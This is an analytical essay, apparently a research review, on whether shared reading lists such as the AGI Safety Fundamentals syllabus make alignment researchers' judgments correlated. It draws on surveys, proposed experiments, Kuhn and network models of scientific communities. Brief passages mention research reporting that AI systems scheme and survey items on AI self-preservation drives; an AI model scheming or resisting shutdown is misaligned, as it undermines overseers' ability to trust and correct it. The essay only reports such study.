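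The choice of texts affects who drops out of a course. Suppose the first week covers philosophical essays on superintelligence and the sixth covers experiments on neural networks. An engineer who dislikes the essays may leave before the experiments, while someone with the opposite tastes may stay because they have had five weeks to make friends. Over time the field would fill up with people who like that kind of essay, even if the essays had changed nobody's opinions. Nobody seems to have compared, in published work, the opinions of people who dropped out of AGI Safety Fundamentals with those of people who stayed, and many of those who dropped out may have just been busy.

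Selection can continue after the course, as with the MATS mentors who tended to prefer applicants whose ranking of AI risks was close to a reference ordering. The mentors may have judged well, since people who know the subject should rank its risks more sensibly.

Selection probably explains much of the agreement that AI could be very dangerous, because people who think the danger is imaginary seldom spend seven weeks of evenings studying it. A course has more scope to influence narrower judgments, such as which technical problem is central or whether a system that misbehaves should count as having the wrong goal, because few applicants will already have firm opinions on those. This is a guess based on the outside studies, in which brief teaching moved loosely held opinions and changed the terms in which judges reasoned. No one has tested it on an alignment course.

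### How to tell influence from selection

An organisation the size of BlueDot could test this by asking applicants what they believe, then randomly assigning those it accepts to one of two syllabi of equal length and quality. One could be the usual list. The other could cover the same topics through different authors, start from a different framing and include full-length arguments that the danger is small. Applicants could agree to this in advance, so the study would not need the secrecy of the meat experiments, in which students did not know that researchers would look at their food receipts.

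Participants talk to each other, so the organisers should randomise whole discussion groups rather than individuals. Each facilitator should lead groups on both syllabi. Otherwise nobody could separate the effect of the readings from that of the facilitator, a weakness of the first meat experiment.

The follow-up would come perhaps one year and three years later, and would have to include everyone the organisers assigned, even people who dropped out after a week. If it covered only those who finished, a syllabus that made sceptics drop out would look like one that had convinced them.

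An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the high end of the Chinese effect, would require about 390 people per syllabus to answer the follow-up. In practice it would require somewhat more, because members of a discussion group influence each other. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 1,570 people per syllabus. BlueDot reported 3,500 people across all its courses for 2024, so it could easily recruit enough people to detect the larger effect but would probably need more than a year to recruit enough for the smaller one.

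Such an experiment could also measure correlated error directly, which none of the outside studies did. Participants would forecast several dozen outcomes that become known within a year or two, such as test scores, company revenues and the results of planned safety experiments. The researchers could then check whether two people who had used the same syllabus erred in the same direction more often than two people who had used different ones. They would need dozens of questions because any group can be wrong about one. They could not check claims about how a superintelligent system would behave, but they could see whether participants' opinions about those claims had changed.

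A cheaper but less reliable study could use the many university groups that copied the Cambridge syllabus and presumably updated their copies at different times. If the organisers kept records, someone could compare people who joined just before and just after each change, much as Cantoni and colleagues did with Chinese provinces. A natural change to study is Ngo's decision in 2022 to make Carlsmith's report optional, which left less in the core readings about whether an AGI would have goals at all. If the readings matter, people who joined a group after it adopted that change should be more likely to take it for granted that an AGI would have goals.

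Neither design measures self-selection, because everyone in it wanted to take the course. To measure it, the organisers would have to ask the application questions of similar people who never applied, such as other machine-learning students at the same universities. Comparing their answers with the applicants' would show how much the two groups differed before anyone started the readings.

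## How alike are alignment researchers' beliefs, and does reading explain it?

Several surveys have asked people in AI safety what they believe, and a few have asked what they have read or what influenced them. Nobody appears to have published alignment researchers' beliefs broken down by what they have read, so the evidence that reading made their beliefs more alike is indirect.

### How widely researchers disagree

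The newest figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. They agreed more closely on when AGI would arrive. The median year by which they gave it a 50% chance was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

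One critic objected that the organisers had picked guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent people in that circle, polled the guests, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders think. Several popular memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more resources for that work. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before they read the memos. Comparing those guests with the ones who answered after reading would have been a small, direct test of how shared reading affects judgments, but the published results don't include that comparison.

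For an older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers in August 2020 what form a disaster would take. Most of the researchers worked at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They were told to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five explanations and "other". The five were a takeover by a superintelligent system (as in Bostrom's book), Christiano's two routes to disaster, war, and deliberate misuse. As a group, the respondents rated all five about equally likely. But as noted in a summary of the survey on LessWrong, individual researchers held definite opinions, which differed so much that they roughly cancelled out.

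Researchers disagree much less on other questions. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024 (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, says fewer than one in ten thought that today's methods would solve alignment before AGI arrives. It quotes this figure in an open letter promoting its own research, so it has an interest in the result. In the comments on the survey, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop added that most of the researchers did not expect AGI within five years.

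### Does disagreement show independence?

These results support the commenter who told KR that most researchers accept only parts of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Two people who put the chance of disaster at 5% and 95% can't both have accepted the same author's conclusion. If everyone in Clarke and colleagues' survey had got their view of the danger from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's scenario should have come out well ahead.

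But the guests at the 2026 summit could disagree this much and still share a large error, like the imaginary students who all put one probability at 50% instead of 10%. If a false premise had tripled all their odds of disaster, correcting it would lower the median from 25% to 10%, and the answers would still range from about 2% to 86%.

The 2020 respondents also chose from a list of five scenarios, which Clarke and colleagues used because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. The core readings of Ngo's syllabus covered three of them. Two researchers could rank the scenarios in opposite orders and still have learned them from the same texts. A survey that asked people to describe the most likely catastrophe in their own words would show more about how independently they think.

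Agreement among researchers is just as ambiguous. Ngo told course participants that no technique had yet been both well tested and likely to scale up, so graduates who answered AE Studio's survey may have learned their pessimism from the course. They may equally have become pessimistic after seeing the methods fall short in experiments. Anyone who followed those experiments closely might have reached the same view without reading Ngo.

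Agreement among researchers is easier to interpret if we know how much contact they had with one another. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, which they picked out from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 using keywords and then a language model. Here AI ethics means research on present harms such as biased decisions, and AI safety is broader than alignment. Of the collaborations, 83.1% linked two safety authors or two ethics authors. Random pairing among authors who worked on only one of the subjects would have given about 51%. Relatively few people connect the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 90.7%.

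The split is less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both subjects or published work that combined them. The study also left out preprints and blog posts, where much alignment research first appears. Co-authorship also doesn't show what researchers read or believed. For example, an ethics researcher may have read *Superintelligence* carefully and rejected it.

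Still, when people who rarely work together agree, they are less likely to have copied one another's opinions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The safety papers were mostly about anticipating risks from more capable systems, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms already happening. Both sets of papers raised concerns about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and inadequate governance. The alignment syllabus probably explains little of this agreement, although researchers in both fields study the same kinds of AI system and could share errors for that reason.

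### Familiarity with the literature

A more direct approach is to compare people who know the alignment literature with people who don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

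People with the first set of opinions tended to know less about AI safety. Field asked about terms such as "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Most people surveyed (63%) had either never heard of instrumental convergence, which Ngo's course taught in week 2, or knew only the name.

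Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with its premises. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the same pattern would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

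Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts' concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that the experts had firm worldviews.

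The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so comparing their final answers would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The philosophy classes on eating meat changed opinions by less than half that much. The experts also read for less than five minutes, whereas an alignment course lasts for weeks.

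Field's averages for different professions are more revealing. In this table, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
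| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The standard readings explain at length why a machine might resist being switched off, and the safety researchers' answers on that question differ greatly from those of the other two groups. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, but the three groups hardly differ on the statement closest to it, which is about drives for self-preservation. The safety researchers also seem much less sure that future AI will have goals than that the danger is real. If they had learned the argument step by step from a syllabus and then accepted its conclusion, their answers about the steps should differ more from the other groups' answers.

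The sample included too few safety researchers to support a strong conclusion about them. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the study. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

### What people say influenced them

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey of about 200 people that Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned Cotra's forecast, ran in autumn 2020. Most of them worked on long-term risks to humanity or were interested in doing so, and Open Philanthropy invited them because it expected their careers to do a lot of good. The survey asked what had led them into this kind of work and what had most increased the good they could expect to do.

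When respondents rated a list of 34 influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and local groups and discussion forums the remaining 10–20%. The writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer scored near the top on several measures, matching or beating some organisations.

Reading looks less important in answers to an open question, where people could name anything, including a parent or a naturally open mind. Rose's *What Helped and Hindered Our Respondents* reports that people listed 867 top influences, up to four each. About 38% of these were specific people or items from the list of 34. Written works made up roughly 15% of that 38%, or about 6% of everything named. Conversations and other direct contact with particular people made up about twice as much as written works.

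These figures probably understate reading, because people also read things through organisations and groups. Someone who credits 80,000 Hours may mean its articles, and university groups often run reading groups. The survey also asked about usefulness rather than belief. A student who was already convinced that AI was dangerous could read Bostrom, learn that it was possible to work on the problem, and switch careers without changing any opinions. Rose thinks that most of the influences took effect between 2015 and 2018, so the survey can't be used to assess the Cambridge course, which began in 2021.

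The survey did find some resistance to the field's oldest texts. Respondents were more often negative about organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong, even though some of these had strongly influenced them. The survey mostly missed people who were put off entirely by the writings, since they would not have entered the field.

### Readers of the Sequences

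LessWrong's surveys have asked the forum's users how much of the Sequences they have read and what they believe. Few of these users were alignment researchers in the early years. Of the 1,090 people in *2011 Survey Results*, 43 worked in AI. About 23% of all respondents had read almost all of the Sequences, and 8% had never looked at them. In the 2023 survey, 38% had read all or nearly all of them.

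The published results for 2011 don't compare readers with non-readers. The closest thing is an analysis of 822 respondents that one user posted in the comments. It scored how strongly each person belonged to the community by combining how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been around, and their karma (the points that users award each other for posts and comments).

People with higher scores thought it less likely that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. They were also more likely to name "unfriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a misaligned system, as the most probable catastrophe. These differences were statistically significant and remained when the user left out time in the community and used only karma and reading. The comment doesn't give the size of the differences. It also can't show how much of them was due to reading,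 because people with a lot of karma had taken part in many discussions too.

Beliefs on two subjects that have little to do with AI offer further evidence about the influence of reading. The Sequences argue at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and people with higher scores thought it more likely to be true. Worrying about AI is no reason to prefer one interpretation of quantum mechanics, so they may well have picked up this belief on LessWrong. But Yudkowsky also recommends cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and the higher scorers were *less* optimistic about it than other users, though more likely to have signed up. Some of this pessimism might come from expecting a catastrophe, which would presumably destroy the frozen bodies. Even so, committed members evidently didn't adopt all of Yudkowsky's views.

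Most average answers in the 2011 survey were within one or two percentage points of those in 2009, although more than six times as many people took part. The organiser thought this made the results a more trustworthy picture of what the community believed. A commenter replied that the newcomers were not independent of the older members, so an early bias could easily persist. The survey may have measured the community's opinion accurately, but the extra respondents added little evidence that the opinion was correct.

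### What else could make researchers alike

Alignment researchers have much more in common than their reading. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they looked at four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. On this account, a book gets much of its influence from the people who recommend it, discuss it and later offer its readers jobs, most of which a list of who had read what wouldn't show.

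Shared funding, rather than shared reading, could explain why researchers' beliefs are alike. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small group of donors with similar views pays for many of the training programmes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, is misguided. He attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, researchers with different reading lists could have ended up working on the same projects.

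Employers influence what researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything that might look bad. Another former researcher there told Transformer that optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Such a filter would bias the evidence available to everyone toward optimism, whereas critics usually accuse alignment researchers of a bias toward pessimism.

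Researchers' private lives may also make their beliefs more alike. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers live together, date one another and spend their evenings together. They also tend to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, said that a stranger needed vetting and that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he knew. Friends hired this way probably share some of the researchers' opinions before they start work.

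Finally, researchers may agree because they have seen the same evidence, which is usually a good reason to agree if the evidence is reliable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim. None mentioned one, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny and only one person read the papers, and Navaie calculates that as many as 28% of alignment papers could still cite such a check. But if the true figure is near zero, a mistake in an influential experiment could mislead researchers even if they had never seen a shared reading list.

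The same small group of researchers often produces and interprets the evidence that AI systems scheme. Transformer quotes a paper warning that most studies reporting scheming come from a tight-knit, overlapping set of authors, and that authors who are worried about AI may read too much into its behaviour. The paper compares this research to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers saw more in the animals' signs than was there. It still takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for better evidence.

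### What data would isolate reading?

A survey could begin to separate these causes by asking researchers which texts they read before entering the field, when they read them, and what they believed before reading them. It would also need to ask about their employers, funders, cities and mentors. Analysts could then compare researchers who have the same employer and city but started from different texts, as well as researchers who started from the same text but went on to work in different places.

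The dates matter because reading can affect beliefs through the other causes. Suppose Bostrom's book persuades a student to move to Berkeley, and new friends there persuade the student that AGI is close. An analysis that compared only people living in Berkeley would attribute none of that change in belief to the book. If the student had moved for other reasons and a friend in Berkeley had lent them the book, more of the change should be attributed to the city.

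Some of the questions should be ones that only people who had learned from a particular text would answer differently, as the many-worlds question happened to be. For example, researchers could read about an unfamiliar AI failure and explain in their own words what went wrong. If people who took Ngo's course were much more likely than others to classify it as outer or inner misalignment, that would be better evidence of a shared framing than agreement that AI is dangerous, which has many possible causes.

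The size of the field limits what any such survey could find. If 400 researchers answered, more than a quarter of the estimated total, and half of them had read a given text, the survey would reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between readers and non-readers. Controlling for employer, city and other factors would make it less sensitive. It would probably miss a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. If that shift were an error, it would still be enough to make the opinions of 100 people only about as informative as those of 50.

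The organiser of LessWrong's 2011 survey released the answers of everyone who had not asked for privacy, about 930 people, so anyone could compare readers of the Sequences with non-readers. It would be more useful for MATS to check whether summer 2026 applicants who had taken BlueDot's alignment course ranked the risks from AI differently from those who had not, although the fault in the form would make the result less clear. Nobody seems to have published anything closer to a direct answer.

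## What does a field gain when everyone reads the same things?

The people who built the alignment course had good reasons for wanting a common reading list, whatever it does to the independence of researchers' judgments. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the Cambridge reading group that the course grew out of and later co-founded BlueDot Impact, explains them in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024). Bernardi thinks that a field forms when people think about a problem within broadly the same framework, and that a course is an excellent way to make that happen. Whoever writes the syllabus frames the field's problems as they see them, "helping others download your model of 'what's going on' more quickly". That makes the syllabus a common cause of researchers' judgments, so the benefits Bernardi hopes for and the correlated errors critics worry about come from the same process.

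### Bernardi's case for the course

A course saves experts' time. Before there was one, researchers had to explain the basic concepts to each newcomer who managed to get a call with them, and recommend the three best blog posts that came to mind. Teaching newcomers still takes time, and the facilitators in summer 2021 must have spent about 300 hours in total in discussion groups, but facilitators don't have to be leading researchers.

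A course also lets in people who lack connections. The old advice to talk to researchers put off people who were afraid of looking foolish or felt unworthy of an expert's time. Applying to a course is less frightening, and people can do it from a city with no alignment researchers. So even if a course narrows what newcomers read, it may bring in a wider range of people, which could make newcomers' judgments less alike.

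Bernardi wants a syllabus to get "everyone singing from the same hymn sheet", partly so that more people can criticise the field's main ideas. Newcomers who can see those ideas in one place can object to them or notice what is missing. This happened at least once, when the early participant spotted the unstated assumption about an AGI's goals, which was possible only because there was a list to check. Compiling a list also reveals gaps in the literature. Bernardi says the course designers often found that no paper explained the concept they wanted to teach.

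Some people already in the field thought the course was unnecessary. They had built up their own understanding from the original sources and suspected that any serious person could do the same. Bernardi partly agrees, and finds it plausible that someone willing to do this was likely to become a successful researcher. But even very able people lose a lot of time looking for good material, and may never find some of the most important ideas. A field also eventually needs more people than will manage to teach themselves this way.

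This is a good answer if the aim is to train more researchers quickly. It doesn't address independence, which the objectors apparently hadn't raised either. A course that saves people from working out their own picture of the field also makes their pictures more alike.

Bernardi admits the benefits are hard to measure, and also uses the post to advertise services as a course designer. One piece of evidence is that people regularly told the organisers the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at top alignment organisations. That may well be true, though an interviewer can easily mistake command of the standard vocabulary for understanding.

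### Kuhn's defence of dogma

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, made a much more ambitious argument for common training. In 1959 he spoke at a Utah conference on identifying scientific talent, shortly after Sputnik had alarmed the American government into spending more on science education. Many educators and psychologists then associated creativity with independence and an open mind. As Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*, the psychologist J. P. Guilford had complained in 1950 that mass education stressed conformity.

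Kuhn defended conformity in his talk "The Essential Tension". Nye (2016) reports in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* that Kuhn told the conference that even the greatest scientists design almost none of their research to be revolutionary. Normal research, he said, is a "highly convergent activity based firmly upon a settled consensus", which scientists acquire from their education. The tension in the title comes from a successful scientist having to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast.

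In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963), Kuhn describes a paradigm as a major scientific achievement that includes a theory and some model examples of how to apply it. Students need the examples to learn how to use the theory. Physics students all learn that force equals mass times acceleration, but knowing the formula isn't enough to apply it to a pendulum. They work through the pendulum, the inclined plane and other standard problems until they can see that a new problem resembles an old one.

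Marletta (2013), in *Dogmatism, Learning and Scientific Practices*, retells Kuhn's comparison of science students to Johnny, a boy who learns about water birds on a walk with his father. His father points to some birds and names them, then tells Johnny whether he names others correctly. By the end Johnny can tell ducks, geese and swans apart without having learned a definition of a swan. Science students similarly accept what the teacher and textbook tell them because they aren't yet competent to do anything else. Kuhn thought this training was as rigid as training in orthodox theology.

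In return, scientists can stop arguing about foundations and spend years on details, which eventually show where the theory fails. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate Mercury's orbit so precisely that they noticed a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century. They would have missed it with a vaguer theory. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained it. Kuhn called such discrepancies anomalies and thought a field would look for a new paradigm only after some became impossible to ignore.

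Karl Popper, who thought science advanced through attempts to refute its theories, accepted that Kuhn's normal science existed but called it "a danger to science". He wrote that the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for". More recently, Schindler has argued in *Normal Science* that Kuhn's normal scientists aren't dogmatic, because they have good grounds for committing to a paradigm.

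### Does Kuhn's argument fit alignment?

If Schindler is right, alignment students have less reason than physics students to take their reading on trust. Newton's theory had a long record of successful predictions before schoolchildren had to learn it. When Ngo wrote his syllabus, alignment had no comparable achievement. Kuhn thought a field acquires its first paradigm when somebody solves important problems so well that others want to continue the work. Even a very good reading list can't substitute for that kind of achievement.

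The syllabus did include something like Kuhn's model examples. A student who has read about the system that ran past its coin can recognise similar behaviour in another system. But Johnny's father could correct him when he called a goose a swan, while researchers may have no agreed way to tell whether a graduate of the course is right to call a new failure inner misalignment, or whether a different label would have been more useful.

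Anomalies also stand out only against a definite expectation. Cotra's forecast put a number on how fast algorithms would improve, so when that number turned out to be far too low, people could see exactly which part of the forecast had failed. The claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals is much harder to refute. If a very capable system showed no sign of having goals, one researcher could treat this as an anomaly, another could say that the system wasn't capable enough, and a third could say that it was hiding its goals.

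Kuhn's argument fits some parts of the field better than others. Researchers who study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it predicts its grader wants, have methods they can teach and results they can compare. They probably gain from common training, as chemists do. But most of the first half of Ngo's syllabus was about future systems that nobody could test.

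Even in a mature science, researchers may not all need the same training. In the mid-twentieth century, chemists had two competing theories of chemical bonds, Linus Pauling's and Robert Mulliken's, with different premises, vocabularies and tools. According to Nye, the theories turned out to be complementary. A researcher has to know some framework well to do detailed work, but a field can support more than one. Kuhn's argument also assumes that individual scientists work within isolated disciplines, according to *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024). Alignment draws on machine learning, philosophy and psychology, so newcomers often already have a framework of their own.

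Ngo's course was far less dogmatic than the training Kuhn described. It asked students for the most plausible ways in which the ideas they were studying could be wrong, and few physics teachers ask first-year students to do that with Newton.

### Can researchers know too much about each other's work?

Kuhn's critics and defenders mostly argued from the history of science. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman instead used computer simulations to study how communication affects a group's chance of finding the truth. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with an example small enough to work through by hand.

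Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, are choosing between an old treatment, which everyone understands well, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D each get an unlucky result, one that had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When all four researchers hear both results and revise their opinions by the rules of probability, the figures fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four are now below one half, so nobody uses the new treatment again. They learn nothing about the new one from using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

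If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. D would have tried the new treatment again, and might have found out that it works.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and saw only the results of their two neighbours. In another, which he calls a wheel, one member of the ring also exchanged results with everybody. In the third, everybody saw everything. He ran each simulation 10,000 times. The ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment, and the fully connected group was the least likely. In the ring, a run of bad luck with the better treatment misled only a few people at first, and others kept testing it. The fully connected group settled much faster.

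The researchers in Zollman's networks begin with different opinions and then share their results, while a syllabus can make opinions similar before anyone has done any research. This can be worse. The four researchers' opening opinions average just under 0.50. If a course had moved all of them to that average, none would have tried the new treatment, however little they talked to each other afterwards. But a course that moved all four to 0.60 would have got everyone to try it.

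The authors on a reading list resemble the best-connected people in a social network, since everyone sees their work. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a research review, describes models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of the people they know. The group's final opinion leans towards the initial guesses of its best-connected members, and two experiments with real people found the same. This is harmful if everyone is equally reliable. But if some people are more reliable than others, the group does best when the reliable ones have the most connections. A good syllabus could therefore make a field more accurate by drawing attention to its most reliable thinkers, provided whoever compiles it can identify them.

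### When the effect disappears

Zollman's result has become a popular argument for keeping researchers apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that keeping researchers apart usually doesn't matter.

Zollman had made the problem very difficult by having the old treatment work 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock and colleagues gave ten researchers 1,000 patients each per round and made the new treatment gradually better. When it worked 51% of the time, the ring was less than two percentage points more likely than the fully connected group to find the right answer. At 52.5% and above, there was no difference.

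Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20, a delay few people would accept for less than one extra percentage point.

So limited communication is useful when there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are hard to tell apart. Otherwise it mainly slows everyone down. In a 2025 review, Zollman accepts that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is, and adds that some ways of preserving different opinions can split a community into hostile camps.

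Much of alignment looks difficult in this sense. Few people work on any one approach, experiments are often small, and two proposals for supervising a superintelligent system may be almost impossible to compare today. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models. Where alignment has no relevant data, neither the ring nor the fully connected group would learn anything.

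Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies than keeping people ignorant. Some researchers could be stubborn or curious enough to keep investigating options that look unpromising. The community could also demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. In the example, everyone could have heard both bad results, as long as D had been stubborn enough to try again. On this view, alignment researchers could all read the same papers without much harm if some of them kept working on ideas that those papers made look unpromising.

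In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman found that either giving researchers extreme starting opinions or limiting what they hear could keep a group from settling on a view too early. Doing both was worse than doing either alone, because the disagreement lasted too long.

### What would newcomers read without a course?

Few newcomers find their own way through a large and varied literature, so such readers are a poor comparison group for people who took the course. KR's complaint that everyone in AI safety had to read Bostrom and Yudkowsky dates from about 2020, before the course had taught anyone. The course can't have caused any uniformity KR had noticed.

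People without a syllabus tend to ask others what to read or look at what is popular. Before the course, asking a researcher meant getting three blog posts, and researchers who knew each other presumably named many of the same ones. A forum that displays votes can make popular posts even more popular. Economists call this an information cascade, and Zollman's review illustrates it with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles.

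People in a line each draw three marbles privately from the same jar, then announce which colour they think is more common in it. You are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your own draw. The second announcement can only push you further toward red, and the third adds no information, because that person would have said red whatever they drew. So you say red, and the people behind you do the same for the same reasons. A long line of people can agree because of what the first one or two happened to draw. Early readers' votes could make an essay a classic in much the same way.

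Even people who set up their own courses may start from the standard one. *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew* describes an eight-week course that students in Christchurch, New Zealand, ran for their own group using BlueDot's materials. About nine people came each week. Even with these materials, the course took about 150 hours of work, and it would probably have taken much longer if the students had had to find different readings.

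The invented example from the common-cause model can show how much this matters. In that example, the average of 100 graduates' judgments had an error variance of 1.04, compared with 0.09 for 100 untaught people, on the unlikely assumption that the untaught people had no errors in common. Suppose instead that popular posts and films have given them a shared error with a variance of *x*, out of each person's total of 9:

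variance of the untaught group's average = *x* + (9 − *x*)/100

This reaches 1.04 when *x* is about 0.96, which means a correlation of only about 0.11 between two untaught people's errors. If the real correlation is higher, the course makes both the group and its members more accurate. The exact threshold depends on invented numbers, but even a weak common influence on untaught people can cancel their apparent advantage.

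A syllabus is also easier to correct than a forum's collective taste, because someone is responsible for it and anyone can check what it includes. After one comment from a former participant, Ngo changed what everyone in the next round would read, which nobody could do for the blog posts that newcomers found by themselves.

On the other hand, a course probably affects each reader more than the same texts would alone, because people discuss them every week and feel obliged to finish. Bernardi puts the completion rate at about 75%, compared with as little as 20% for large online courses. A popular course can also reach thousands of people who would otherwise have read nothing on the subject, or come to it later from another field.

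### When common reading helps and when it harms

A lot depends on how quickly people can find out that the reading was wrong.

| What everyone reads | What could reveal a mistake | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|
| How to train a system with human feedback | Trying it | Days or weeks |
| A forecast that states its assumptions as numbers | Measuring those quantities | A few years, as with Cotra's report |
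| An argument that very capable AI will pursue its own goals | The behaviour of systems more capable than today's | Unknown, and possibly too long |

Common reading clearly helps with material like that in the first row, because everybody learns the method sooner and a mistake in the instructions won't last. A shared mistake about the questions in the last row could survive for as long as people keep teaching it, so a field gains most there from people who learned the subject in some other way. Unfortunately, newcomers also most want guidance on those questions, because they can't run an experiment to settle them.

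Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many methods help teams solve hard problems by keeping different solutions under consideration for a while before the team agrees on one. Some of these methods sound like defects, such as people being slow to change their habits or misunderstanding each other.

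Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment that suggests a compromise. People who could always see their group's answers explored too little, so they found very good solutions less often, but everyone benefited when somebody did find one. Groups whose members saw each other's solutions only every third round explored enough on their own and still copied good ideas. The nearest equivalent in a reading course would be having participants write down their own answer to a question before they read the standard one. Ngo's participants didn't have to think about the discussion prompts in advance, so many probably heard other people's answers before settling on their own.

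## How have course designers tried to widen the sources?

Most of the dissent in Ngo's syllabus was in the optional readings, such as Hanson's economics and the long argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Optional texts are the easiest way to widen a course because they don't displace core readings, but they help only if people read them.

### Changes within BlueDot's alignment course

Adam Jones, who worked on BlueDot's AI alignment course, looked at which readings participants had ticked off on the course website (*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 2024). Optional readings were rarely ticked by more than 20 people. Others may have read them without ticking them, and those who ticked them may have been the most committed participants. Jones still concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort on the core readings.

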